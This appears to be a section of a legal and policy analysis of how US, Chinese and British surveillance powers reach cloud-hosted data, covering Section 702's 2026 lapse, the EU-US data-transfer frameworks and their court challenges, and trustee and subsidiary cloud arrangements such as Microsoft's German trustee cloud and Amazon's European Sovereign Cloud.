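There has been a dispute over whether businesses less directly involved in handling messages must take part. In 2022 the surveillance court sided with an unnamed company that had refused, and the review court upheld the decision in 2023. The published opinions are heavily redacted, but The New York Times reported that the case concerned a data-centre service, according to a summary by the National Criminal Justice Association, *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill*. The newspaper's sources said the judges found that the service did not itself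 let users send or receive messages. Senator Chris Van Hollen later told the Senate that the company was a data centre, The Intercept (2024) reported.

Congress overrode the ruling in April 2024. According to ODNI, the definition now also covers other service companies with access to equipment that is used, or could be used, to carry or store communications. It exempts hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, but does not list data centres or colocation providers, which rent out space for customers' own machines, among the exemptions. ZwillGen, an American law firm, had warned that an earlier draft would cover both.

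As worded, the law covers data-centre operators, so it could affect even fully local hosting. A French host may keep its servers in a building that an American colocation company owns. The US government could not easily send the host a directive, but it could try sending one to the colocation company. That company would have physical access to the machines but probably no passwords or encryption keys, so it might have little of use to hand over.

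The government promised to use the wider definition narrowly. According to the Senate intelligence committee's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), the definition is intended to cover "exclusively" the type of provider in the court case, and the number of such companies is "extremely small". The Justice Department agreed to give Congress a classified list of these companies and to report every six months on how it applied the definition.

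Senator Ron Wyden objected, with some reason, that the promise bound nobody, including the administration that made it. The committee's statement went into the record on 2 May, after the act became law on 20 April, so a court might give it little weight. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chair, proposed an amendment to write the limit into law, but it was dropped from the defence bill that December. A later bill in the U.S. Congress would repeal the wider definition while extending Section 702 for four years.

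The text does not mention AI. A company that operates the chips running someone else's model would seem to qualify as a provider with access to equipment, provided that users' questions and the model's answers count as electronic communications. The Justice Department's promise might exclude such a company, but outsiders cannot check because the type of service in the case remains officially secret. No directive to an AI company has become public.

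### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), also from the Congressional Research Service, explains that existing orders, authorisations and directives stay in force until they expire. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the court approved a year of collection in March 2026, and Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the last day as 17 March 2027.

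The lapse does not automatically release companies from the directives, because the transition rules preserve them, along with the companies' immunity from lawsuits for complying and the court's power to hold a company in contempt. In 2008, after the temporary law had expired, the court ruled that directives issued under it still bound Yahoo. Documents unsealed in 2014 showed that the government had sought fines of $250,000 a day against the company.

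The March order is still secret. In September, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the government had missed the legal deadline for releasing it.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, still describes Section 702 as lapsed, though its latest news on the negotiations dates from 18 November. Supporters want to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress sits in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, argued that a renewal next year would be "very different" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

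The main dispute is whether agents should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' communications. The outcome matters little to European customers, because the proposed warrant would protect only Americans.

If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target after March. That would be a large change, given that 349,823 targets were covered without such orders and 606 with them. But it would help a ministry less than most targets. An individual order requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and FISA defines "foreign power" to include any component of a foreign government, so a judge would easily find that a health ministry qualifies.

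The government also has other ways to collect intelligence. Six days before the lapse, the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to identify alternative methods and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to fill the gap.

### Collection that needs no company

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents have amended, covers most American spying abroad. It sets the general rules for the intelligence agencies and is the NSA's basic authority for collecting foreign communications outside the United States. The order gives the NSA no power to compel companies, but the agency can collect communications without it by intercepting traffic, breaking into systems or receiving material from allied services. The surveillance court does not approve this work. ODNI's annual report gives counts for the FISA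 programmes but no count of targets under the order.

The best-known example also came from Snowden's documents. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were intercepting data on the private links that Google and Yahoo each used between their data centres abroad. According to the Post, the NSA took in more than 181 million records in one 30-day period. Both companies were already complying with directives under PRISM, and both said they had not agreed to this collection. Google sped up its work to encrypt the links.

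A hosting contract does not restrict this kind of collection, because it binds only the customer and the host, not the NSA. A host's promise to fight every foreign demand in court does not help when the NSA collects data without sending the host a demand. French ownership and a data centre in Lyon would help the ministry only by changing what there is to intercept and how well the host defends it.

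Moving to a local host could even take the ministry's data out of the only one of these systems that involves a court. American providers can fairly point this out, and add that they spend more on security than a small European host does. But the NSA can also use the executive order against an American provider's overseas network, as Google found. A directive also takes less effort and is more dependable than breaking into a system, which may fail and causes a diplomatic row if it comes out. Local hosting probably lowers the risk if the host's security is nearly as good as the American provider's, but may raise it if the security is much worse.

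Communications can also be intercepted on a friendly government's territory. In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that the NSA had used its partnership with Denmark's military intelligence service to spy on senior officials in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway via internet cables that run through Denmark. Even if a ministry's files never leave the country, its doctors' questions and answers travel over networks, some of which cross borders.

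### China's duty to cooperate

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens under Chinese jurisdiction to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence bodies request that help. Obstructing their work can lead to 15 days' detention or criminal charges.

Governments that have restricted Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, often cite Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law. Huawei relied on a 2018 opinion in which the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law does not let the state force equipment makers to plant back doors. The National Intelligence Law also requires intelligence bodies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, answered that the wording matters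 little if a company that refused could not count on an independent court to back it.

Clarke's reply seems stronger, and it marks the clearest difference from the American system. An American provider refused a surveillance directive and won in secret proceedings, though Congress then changed the law. No comparable Chinese case has become public. Chinese firms run only a small share of the projects that Richardson and colleagues counted, so this matters mostly to states that rent from Chinese firms. The Chinese law would affect the ministry if it chose a Chinese provider or a European company with a Chinese parent.

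### Britain's notice to Apple

Britain can order a company to change its product. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can issue a technical capability notice requiring a communications company to maintain the ability to give the authorities data. This can include being able to remove encryption that the company itself applied. A senior judge must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission. The authorities still need separate authorisation to obtain anyone's data.

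In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice the month before. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups and other files so that Apple cannot read them, and reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted the existence of the case kept secret, but the tribunal refused in April.

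In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September, this time limited to British users' data. The Home Office does not confirm or deny individual notices, so no official statement shows whether the second one is in force.

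The first notice is the more worrying precedent for other countries. If Apple had complied worldwide, an official in Paris would have lost the protection of an encrypted backup because of a British order, even though neither the official nor the data had any connection with Britain. The official could not have foreseen this from the company's nationality, since Apple is American and Washington opposed the demand.

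### What secrecy does to the evidence

All these powers come with secrecy requirements. A Section 702 directive requires the company to keep the collection secret. The FBI can also use national security letters to demand customer and billing records without a judge's approval. It can forbid the recipient to mention the letter, although the recipient may ask a court to lift the ban.

American law lets companies publish the number of intelligence orders they receive only in broad bands, which is why Microsoft's figures are so imprecise. Figures for FISA orders must also be at least six months old. When a product receives its first such order, the company must wait 540 days before including it in the figures. If a new AI assistant received its first order in January 2026, the order could not appear until the middle of 2027.

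The absence of known cases is weak evidence, because the public would see none whether agencies had never collected a European hospital's data through its cloud provider or had done so lawfully and kept it secret. A provider's statement that it knows of no such disclosure is somewhat stronger evidence, but it cannot cover interception that the provider never noticed, and the law may limit what the provider can say.

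The leaks show that health organisations can be targets. In December 2013 the Guardian, reporting on Snowden's documents, named UNICEF and the French medical charity Médecins du Monde among the targets of GCHQ and the NSA. Those documents are well over a decade old and do not show how the agencies use cloud or AI services today. Nor does the secrecy prove constant surveillance. The slide about servers led many people to believe in a kind of access that the Oversight Board did not find.

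A customer can more easily find out what its provider could hand over. Signal, an encrypted messaging service, received a grand jury subpoena in October 2026 and produced only the dates when the account was created and last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. That was a criminal case, but an intelligence directive could not have obtained stored messages that Signal did not have. With its notice to Apple, Britain was trying to change what data the company would have.

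## What the history of EU–US data transfers shows about legal promises

Intelligence orders are secret, so a foreign customer depends heavily on the promises of the government that issues them. Since 2000, the United States has given the European Union assurances about Europeans' personal data three times, so that companies could send the data to the US. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down the first two arrangements, and an appeal over the third is now pending there.

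All three work in much the same way. American companies sign up to a set of privacy rules, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can act against those that break them. The European Commission then issues an adequacy decision covering the companies that have signed up. The American government's promise about its own access to the data changed each time.

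| Framework | In force | Promise about access by US agencies | Where Europeans could complain about it | Result in the EU courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | July 2000 to October 2015 | None | Nowhere | Court of Justice struck it down in *Schrems I* |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 to July 2020 | Officials' letters and a presidential directive | An ombudsperson in the State Department | Court of Justice struck it down in *Schrems II* |
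| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023 | An executive order | The Data Protection Review Court, part of the Justice Department | General Court upheld it, appeal pending |

### Safe Harbor and Schrems I

Under Safe Harbor, companies certified each year to the US Department of Commerce that they followed seven principles, such as telling people why they collected data and letting them see it. The FTC could act against a company that broke this public promise, because doing so deceived consumers. It brought its first Safe Harbor cases in 2009, nine years after the scheme began.

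National security and American law enforcement requirements took precedence over the Safe Harbor principles. That exception attracted little attention until June 2013, when the Snowden documents described PRISM. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then asked Ireland's data protection commissioner to stop Facebook's Irish company from sending his data to the United States. The commissioner rejected the complaint, partly because the European Commission had already found Safe Harbor adequate. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

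On 6 October 2015, the Court ruled that "adequate" protection means protection "essentially equivalent" to what people have in the EU. The Commission had made no finding on whether American law limited the US government's access to transferred data or gave Europeans a legal remedy, so the Court declared its decision invalid. It added that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications would violate the essence of the right to privacy. National regulators must examine complaints like Schrems's even when an adequacy decision exists, the Court held, although only the Court of Justice can strike the decision down.

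In its Safe Harbor ruling, the EU Court of Justice faulted the European Commission for approving the arrangement even though the United States had promised nothing about surveillance under it. People often misremember the ruling as a finding that the United States had broken its word.

### Privacy Shield and Schrems II

Negotiators had a replacement nine months later, this time with assurances about intelligence. These assurances rested mainly on a 2014 directive from President Obama, which required intelligence agencies to extend some privacy protections to foreigners and limited the uses of data collected in bulk. The State Department also appointed an ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints.

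The promise weakened without anyone revoking it. The ombudsperson left with the Obama administration in January 2017, and acting officials filled the post until the Senate confirmed a successor in June 2019. For much of that time the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the agency that had reported on PRISM, had too few members to act.

Schrems, meanwhile, had revised his complaint after Facebook told the Irish regulator that it relied largely on standard contractual clauses. These are Commission-approved terms in which the recipient promises to protect the data. The regulator asked the Irish courts whether the clauses were valid, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice.

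On 16 July 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the standard contractual clauses and struck down Privacy Shield. It found that Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 did not limit surveillance of foreigners to what was strictly necessary. Obama's directive bound the agencies but gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in court. The ombudsperson reported to the Secretary of State, had no special protection against dismissal, and had no demonstrated power to issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies.

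The Court's reasoning on the clauses bears more directly on hosting. A contract binds the two companies that sign it but not the American government. A European company using the clauses must therefore check whether the destination country's law lets the recipient keep its promises. If it does not, the company must add safeguards that work or stop sending the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) later advised on which technical measures might be enough.

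Facebook kept sending the data to the US throughout the ten years after Schrems's first complaint, even though he won twice at the EU's highest court. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined its parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion and gave it about five months to suspend the transfers. The Commission approved the third framework in July, before the deadline.

### The safeguards in the third framework

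Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022, responds to *Schrems II*. It allows signals intelligence (the interception of communications and other electronic signals) only for listed objectives, and requires the collection to be necessary and proportionate. These limits apply to collection under both Executive Order 12333 and Section 702. The order still permits bulk collection for a shorter list of purposes, and the president can add to that list in secret.

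A European who suspects unlawful surveillance complains to a national data protection authority, which passes the complaint to Washington. An official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates, and the complainant can then ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the decision. Three judges hear the case, and a security-cleared advocate argues for the complainant's interests. The judges can see classified files and order the agencies to delete data. Complainants do not have to show that anyone spied on them, but they never learn whether anyone did. The court's standard reply says only that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy.

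The "court" sits outside the American judiciary. The Attorney General appoints its judges from outside the government for fixed terms and can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct. In *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, Christakis, Propp and Swire explain that its designers avoided the ordinary federal courts because those courts hear only people who can show a concrete injury, and most targets of secret surveillance cannot. A statute creating a special court would probably have prompted lawsuits over whether Congress could protect its judges from dismissal.

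The order also has the Attorney General consult the oversight board when choosing the judges, and it asks the board to review the complaints process every year.

### The oversight board loses its members

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's three Democratic members. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported that this left one Republican on a board that needs three members to do oversight work. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued and won in May.

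The government appealed, and on 1 July three appeal judges suspended the ruling while the case continued. Their order, the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), notes that the statute governing the board does not explicitly restrict the president's power to remove members. The judges declined to infer a restriction because the board advises and does not decide cases. LeBlanc and Felten had argued that their removal would leave the board unable to work, but the judges said the Supreme Court had not accepted a similar argument about other agencies.

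In October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on the FTC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The appeal was apparently still undecided in November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to side with the members.

If the appeal judges' reading is right, the board was never as secure as Europeans had assumed. The Commission had described it as independent, but Congress had not protected its members from dismissal. Custom had largely protected them until 2025. The executive order still stands, but the dismissals left the board unable to carry out the checks the order calls for.

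### Latombe's challenge

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament who also sits on the board of France's data protection authority, sued in a personal capacity to annul the adequacy decision. On 3 September 2025 the General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected every claim. According to *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, the court found that the Data Protection Review Court was independent enough and that American law sufficiently limited bulk collection. It also found American rules on data security and automated decisions close enough to the EU's.

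Latombe argued that an independent body must approve bulk collection beforehand. The General Court read *Schrems II* as requiring only that judges can review it afterwards.

The General Court considered only the law and facts as they stood in July 2023, so it disregarded the later dismissals at the oversight board, even though its judgment relies partly on that board. *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* (Allioui, 2025) criticises this and argues that the Court of Justice has judged adequacy decisions by the situation at the time of the case. The French text of the *Schrems* rulings already uses *substantiellement*, which weakens Allioui's other argument, that the General Court lowered the standard from "essential" to "substantial" equivalence. A better criticism is that the judges drew mainly on the European Court of Human Rights, which gives governments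 more latitude on national security than the Court of Justice does.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), he disputes the General Court's findings on how judges of the Data Protection Review Court are appointed and removed, and on whether an executive regulation can create a tribunal "established by law". He also objects again that bulk collection needs no prior approval and that the president can secretly change its purposes. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

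The Court of Justice may never reach those questions. EU law lets individuals challenge a general measure directly only if it affects them in particular ways, and the General Court did not decide whether Latombe met that test. At the Cross-Border Data Forum's panel *The Future of the EU-U.S. DPF* (2025), the law professor Théodore Christakis predicted that the Court would reject the case because Latombe is in the same position as millions of other users. Joe Jones, of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, expected the judges to find the matter too important to dismiss that way. Schrems avoided the problem in both of his cases by going through the Irish regulator and courts. If the Court dismissed Latombe's case for the reason Christakis gave, the framework would stay in force without a ruling from the EU's highest court on whether it is sound, and a new challenge would have to start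 in a national court.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The next setback affected the commercial side of the framework. A 1914 law had barred presidents from dismissing FTC commissioners without a reason such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter. Biometric Update's *Trump’s firing of FTC members puts US-EU data transfers at risks* reported that Berin Szóka, who runs the think tank TechFreedom, soon warned that the firings at both agencies had probably doomed the adequacy decision. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the 1914 restriction was unconstitutional, and it overruled the 1935 precedent that had upheld it.

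The GDPR tells the Commission to consider whether a country has an independent data protection supervisor, and for the US the Commission had named the FTC. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by Schrems's campaign group noyb, counts 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision and calls for the Commission to withdraw it. The count proves little, but a letter of 31 July from the EDPB's chair, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026), cites the paragraphs in which the Commission relied on the limits on removing FTC commissioners that the Supreme Court had just struck down. The letter asks the Commission to assess whether the ruling affects the framework. On 9 July, TACD (2026), a coalition of consumer groups from both sides of the Atlantic, had already asked the Commission to revoke the decision if it found American oversight insufficiently independent.

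There is a separate dispute over whether the ruling also undermines the safeguards against surveillance. noyb calls the Data Protection Review Court an executive body whose independence rests on an order that Trump can change at any moment. Christakis and colleagues answer that *Slaughter* stops Congress from restricting the president but does not stop the executive from restricting itself. They cite older Supreme Court cases, including one about the Watergate special prosecutor, which hold that the government must obey its own regulations until it properly repeals them. They add that the justices did not decide the status of judges outside the ordinary courts, and kept the rule that allows job protection for lower-ranking officers.

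Their reading of *Slaughter* is persuasive. Kenneth Propp, one of the three, had warned at the 2025 panel that the review court's independence might become untenable if the Supreme Court took a very strong view of presidential power. But the argument shows only that the protection is legally valid while it lasts. A president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress or the EU. To repeal its regulation, the Justice Department would have to give reasons and follow a slower, public procedure, but the EU could not veto the repeal.

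In *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Max Noll proposes repairing the FTC with the same device, an order in which the president promises not to remove commissioners without cause. Noll doubts there is enough good faith for it to work, since the dismissed oversight board members say their removal already violated Biden's order.

*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that officials from both governments defended the framework in November. Alex Greenstein of the Commerce Department said the FTC kept all its powers to enforce companies' promises and that few complaints get that far. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side, other legal tools for transfers were unaffected, and an assessment was continuing. Greenstein is right about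 the FTC's powers, but the EDPB had asked about its independence. Schrems was still preparing a new complaint.

### The case that protection improved

Despite these disputes, the rules have become stricter each time. Europeans could not complain about surveillance under Safe Harbor. Privacy Shield let them complain to an official who could not bind the agencies, and now they can complain to a panel that can require agencies to delete data. The order's limits also protect data that companies send under standard contractual clauses, even if the recipient never joined the framework.

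The institutions that have examined the arrangement mostly support this view. In its first review, in 2024, the Commission concluded that the United States had put the framework's main elements in place, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework*. The General Court agreed on the law. The order has also remained in force after the president who signed it left office, even though the next president readily dismissed the oversight board's members. The order exists because the Court of Justice struck down the framework's predecessor.

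The evidence so far is about rules, and there is much less about what the agencies do in practice. The number of Section 702 targets rose by a fifth in 2025, which is consistent with full compliance with the order or none. Complainants learn nothing from the standard reply, and the dismissals severely weakened the body best placed to report on whether the agencies comply. European legal protection against American surveillance is probably better than it was in 2013, but no outsider can say whether the agencies collect less.

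### The Commission and Microsoft 365

In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates the EU's own institutions, found that the European Commission itself had broken data protection law in its use of Microsoft 365. The Commission had not specified clearly enough what personal data Microsoft could collect and why, and had not ensured proper protection for data leaving the EU. The regulator ordered it to stop transfers to Microsoft and its subcontractors in countries without an adequacy decision by 9 December 2024. The Commission and Microsoft both asked the General Court to annul the order.

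The Supervisor closed the enforcement case in July 2025, after the Commission had changed its contract and instructions. The new terms limit who can receive data outside the EU and for what purposes. They also provide that, for data processed in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), only EU or member state law can require Microsoft to disclose data or to keep a disclosure request secret.

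The regulator forced a large customer and its supplier to narrow the flow of data, and the Commission kept its office software. But the result relies on a contract between the Commission and Microsoft, which cannot cancel an American warrant. The Court of Justice warned about this kind of promise in *Schrems II*. The suspension order also did not cover transfers to countries with an adequacy decision, including the United States for companies in the framework. If the Court struck the framework down, the Commission would have to justify some of its own transfers again.

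### From transfers to hosting

Transfer law governs data that someone sends abroad, while sovereign hosting mostly concerns data that stays at home with a company that a foreign state can give orders to. Under EDPB guidance from 2023, a European customer that uses a European processor has not made a transfer merely because foreign law also applies to that processor. A transfer happens if the processor obeys a foreign order and sends the data abroad. The health ministry could therefore keep its files in an American provider's Frankfurt region even if the Court of Justice struck down the framework, though it would still have to show that the provider offers sufficient guarantees.

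French judges have had to decide which safeguards are sufficient. In October 2020, three months after *Schrems II*, critics asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to suspend the national health data platform hosted on Microsoft's cloud. The judge accepted that American authorities might demand the data from Microsoft and called for stronger safeguards, but refused to suspend the platform, partly because researchers needed it during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2021 the same court let the booking company Doctolib keep vaccination appointments on servers run by Amazon's Luxembourg subsidiary. The judge relied on a contractual duty to contest foreign demands, the deletion of appointment data within three months, and a French third party that held the encryption keys. In both cases the judges treated foreign access as a real risk even though the data stayed in Europe,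 and weighed it against the safeguards and the need for the service.

Promises that an executive controls are almost as weak for hosting as they are for data transfers. The Justice Department has advised approaching a business before its cloud provider and has undertaken to use the wider Section 702 definition narrowly, but both commitments are easier to drop than Executive Order 14086. Hosting at home may even put people outside the order's complaints system, which covers data transferred to the United States from an approved country. It is unclear whether the system would cover a file that stayed in Frankfurt until a US agency obtained it.

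The slowness of the courts is a problem for sovereign hosting too. For about 19 of the 26 years since July 2000, data crossed the Atlantic under two decisions that the Court of Justice later struck down, and neither ruling retrieved data that agencies had already copied. Hosting cases could take longer to start, because a customer may not know that its provider has obeyed a secret order. Schrems could complain because it was publicly known that Facebook sent its users' data to America.

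Users have also kept relying on American companies after each ruling. Allioui counted more than 2,800 companies in the third framework in October 2025, and Duball reports more than 3,700 participants in November 2026, after *Slaughter*. A ministry that plans to leave a provider if the law changes should allow years for the move, because France's health platform has needed that long.

Hosting can leave the customer with more control than a data transfer does. Under the frameworks, an American company normally receives data it can read, and the customer's protection after that is almost entirely legal. With hosting, the ministry can still decide who runs the machines, who holds the keys and how long the system keeps a doctor's questions, so a failed promise need not expose everything. However, a regulator can stop a transfer by giving orders to the European sender, while hosting involves no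 regular flow to stop.

The ministry also can't use the *Schrems* rulings to estimate how likely it is that someone will read its files, because the judges compared legal systems and did not investigate actual surveillance. The frameworks don't cover withdrawal of service either, since none of them obliges the United States to let a company keep serving European customers.

Few hosting arrangements avoid transfers. If the provider's engineers in the United States can open the ministry's files to fix a fault, the EDPB treats that as a transfer, even if the files never leave the server in Frankfurt. Backups and usage records sent to the parent company raise the same issue. The ministry would need the framework or standard contractual clauses for each transfer, and would have to revisit them after a ruling against the United States. The ministry can avoid much of that work by requiring support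 staff, backups and logs to stay in the EU, but the provider would still have to obey an American order for the files.

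## Subsidiaries, trustees and licensed local operators

An American order can reach files in Frankfurt if an American company is able to fetch them. Providers have tried to prevent this by putting another company in charge of the service. Some have set up local subsidiaries, Microsoft once put a German trustee in control of access to customer data, and Google and Microsoft now license their technology to European operators. These arrangements work only if the company that receives the order doesn't control the data and American courts have little leverage over the company that does.

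### Schwartz's three models

In *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, the American law professor Paul Schwartz (2018) argued that judges were deciding cases about data abroad without looking at how the cloud in question worked. He described three cloud models, all from the position of a provider headquartered in the United States.

In a data shard cloud, such as Google's, the network splits files into pieces and keeps moving them between data centres in many countries. A 2017 case in Pennsylvania showed that only Google's legal team in the United States could retrieve such data for investigators, wherever it was stored.

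In a data localization cloud, the provider keeps the data in one country or region. The localization is complete if staff can open the data only from there, and partial if staff elsewhere can open it too. The emails in the Microsoft Ireland case were in a partly localized cloud, because employees in Redmond could retrieve them from Dublin.

A data trust cloud divides the work between two companies. A data manager looks after the hardware and software, and only a data trustee outside the United States can access the data.

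The same American law gives different results because its tests depend on who can open the data and from where. A warrant under the Stored Communications Act covers whatever the provider has in its possession, custody or control, so a provider that can't open the data has a defence that Microsoft lacked in the Irish case. If American and foreign law conflict, the judge also considers how close the provider's ties to the United States are. Schwartz worked through the main legal routes and expected these results:

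| Legal route | Data shard | Data localization | Data trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant for stored communications | Covers the data, and the provider's American access weakens any objection based on foreign law | Covers the data, but the objection is stronger if nobody in the US can open it | Provider can argue that it lacks control and send police to the trustee |
| Treaty request | Irrelevant, because courts treat the search as domestic | Goes to the country where the data is | Goes to the trustee's country, whose law applies |
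| Foreign intelligence directive | Applies if staff open the data from the US | Probably applies if staff can open the data from the US, but no published ruling settles it | Unlikely to work against a foreign trustee, though agencies could still intercept the data |

Most of these entries are predictions. Schwartz wrote in the year Congress passed the CLOUD Act, and he acknowledged research support from Microsoft, then the only company using a data trust. His reasoning about control still seems right, because it follows from the wording of the statute. His forecast that customers abroad would "route around" American law by moving to localized and trust clouds has held up less well, since Microsoft closed its trust cloud to new customers that same year.

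### The German trustee cloud

Microsoft announced the trustee cloud in November 2015, two years after the Snowden documents appeared, and opened it in 2016. It offered Azure, and later Office 365, from data centres in Frankfurt and Magdeburg. The trustee was T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom.

T-Systems alone held the encryption keys. According to Schwartz, Microsoft's engineers had to ask T-Systems for access, for example to do maintenance. T-Systems checked the request, let them into only the service concerned for as long as the job took, supervised them, and then ended their access. It also handled demands from police and courts. Contracts bound Microsoft, T-Systems and the customer, and a trust arrangement under German law generally barred Microsoft from the data without the trustee's permission.

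Microsoft told customers that it could not comply with government demands because it had neither custody of the data nor access to it. This was a good argument under the wording of the CLOUD Act. An American judge could have ordered Microsoft to request access, but the trustee, T-Systems, was free to refuse, so Microsoft had no right to obtain the data. An order to T-Systems might have been harder to resist, because its parent, Deutsche Telekom, controls the American mobile operator T-Mobile US. There is no public ruling on either point.

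Microsoft gave up the trustee cloud for commercial reasons. In August 2018 it announced ordinary German regions connected to its worldwide network and stopped taking new customers for the trustee service, which it shut down in October 2021. Microsoft said that customers' needs had shifted and that the isolation limited what it could offer. The trustee service cost more than the standard cloud and got new features later or not at all.

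The trustee cloud would have protected the health ministry's files from an American warrant better than Microsoft's ordinary regions did. But the ministry would have had to move everything after about five years. Until then, its AI assistant would probably have run on older technology, since providers tend to release new AI services in their main clouds first.

### Amazon's German subsidiary

Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. The first data centres are in the German state of Brandenburg, and Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion in the project by 2040. Amazon set up a German parent company with three German subsidiaries to run the service, and it owns the whole group. EU citizens manage these companies, and the advisory board includes people from outside Amazon. Only staff who live in the EU operate the cloud, and Amazon has said it will gradually move to employing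 only EU citizens there.

Amazon's European cloud is also technically separate from its other clouds. It has its own systems for billing and user permissions, so customers need new accounts, and the records these systems produce stay in the EU. Amazon designed the cloud to keep running if its connections to the rest of the world fail, and staff in Europe have a copy of the source code they would need to maintain it. In Schwartz's terms, this is a complete data localization cloud, or close to one.

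In Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a text sponsored by Amazon, Mustafa Isik, who leads the company's sovereign cloud technology, divides sovereignty into two parts. Data sovereignty covers where the data is and who can access it, and operational sovereignty covers whether the service survives disruption and whether customers can understand how it works. Neither part covers who owns the company. For protection against American orders, Amazon relies mainly on its narrow reading of the CLOUD Act and on hardware meant to keep its own operators out of customers' machines, so the German companies are at most an additional protection.

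The operating companies are GmbHs, the usual form of private company in Germany. A GmbH's shareholders can normally give its managing directors binding instructions and dismiss them at any time. As their sole shareholder, Amazon therefore seems to have a legal right to obtain the companies' records, which would satisfy even the stricter of the two tests that American courts use for control. The main obstacle is that directors don't have to follow an instruction to break the law.

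### The Cologne opinion on parent companies

The German interior ministry put this problem to legal scholars at the University of Cologne, whose opinion became public after a freedom of information request. Datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data law, dates the opinion to March 2025. The ministry asked what powers American agencies have over cloud data, and whether those powers still apply if an American company founds a German subsidiary and runs the cloud on German soil. It also asked whether foreign providers fall under American jurisdiction, and whether an American provider could escape its duties by locking itself out of the data.

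The scholars concluded that a German subsidiary does not remove the duty to disclose if the American parent can obtain the data from it. They relied on a 1959 ruling about First National City Bank of New York, which held that a company controls its records if any officer has the power to have them sent to head office for any business purpose. An American judge could therefore order a parent to instruct its subsidiary to hand over the data, and impose fines or criminal penalties if the parent didn't comply.

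This argument has a gap, because the 1959 case was about a bank's foreign branches, which are part of the bank itself, whereas a subsidiary is a legally separate company. Other American decisions partly fill the gap. In a 1979 antitrust case about uranium, a federal court in Chicago treated a company as controlling another's records if it could elect most of the other's directors, as Amazon clearly can with its subsidiary. The Cologne conclusion is therefore probably right for a wholly owned subsidiary, but less certain if the parent owns only part of the company.

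The opinion is weaker on whether a provider can lock itself out of its customers' data. The scholars accept that a provider without the decryption keys probably doesn't have possession, custody or control, and that the Stored Communications Act doesn't forbid such a design. But they warn that a provider which regularly receives demands might have a duty to keep data available for them, and could face fines or prosecution. The court decision they cite for this duty comes from a civil lawsuit over lost evidence, and a duty not to destroy evidence is different from a duty to be able to read what a customer has encrypted.

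They also say they could not predict how an American judge would weigh EU data protection against an investigation, or tell whether the law contains a general duty to store data. They found it less clear whether a Section 702 order to a covered company extends to its parent or sister companies than whether it extends to its subsidiaries.

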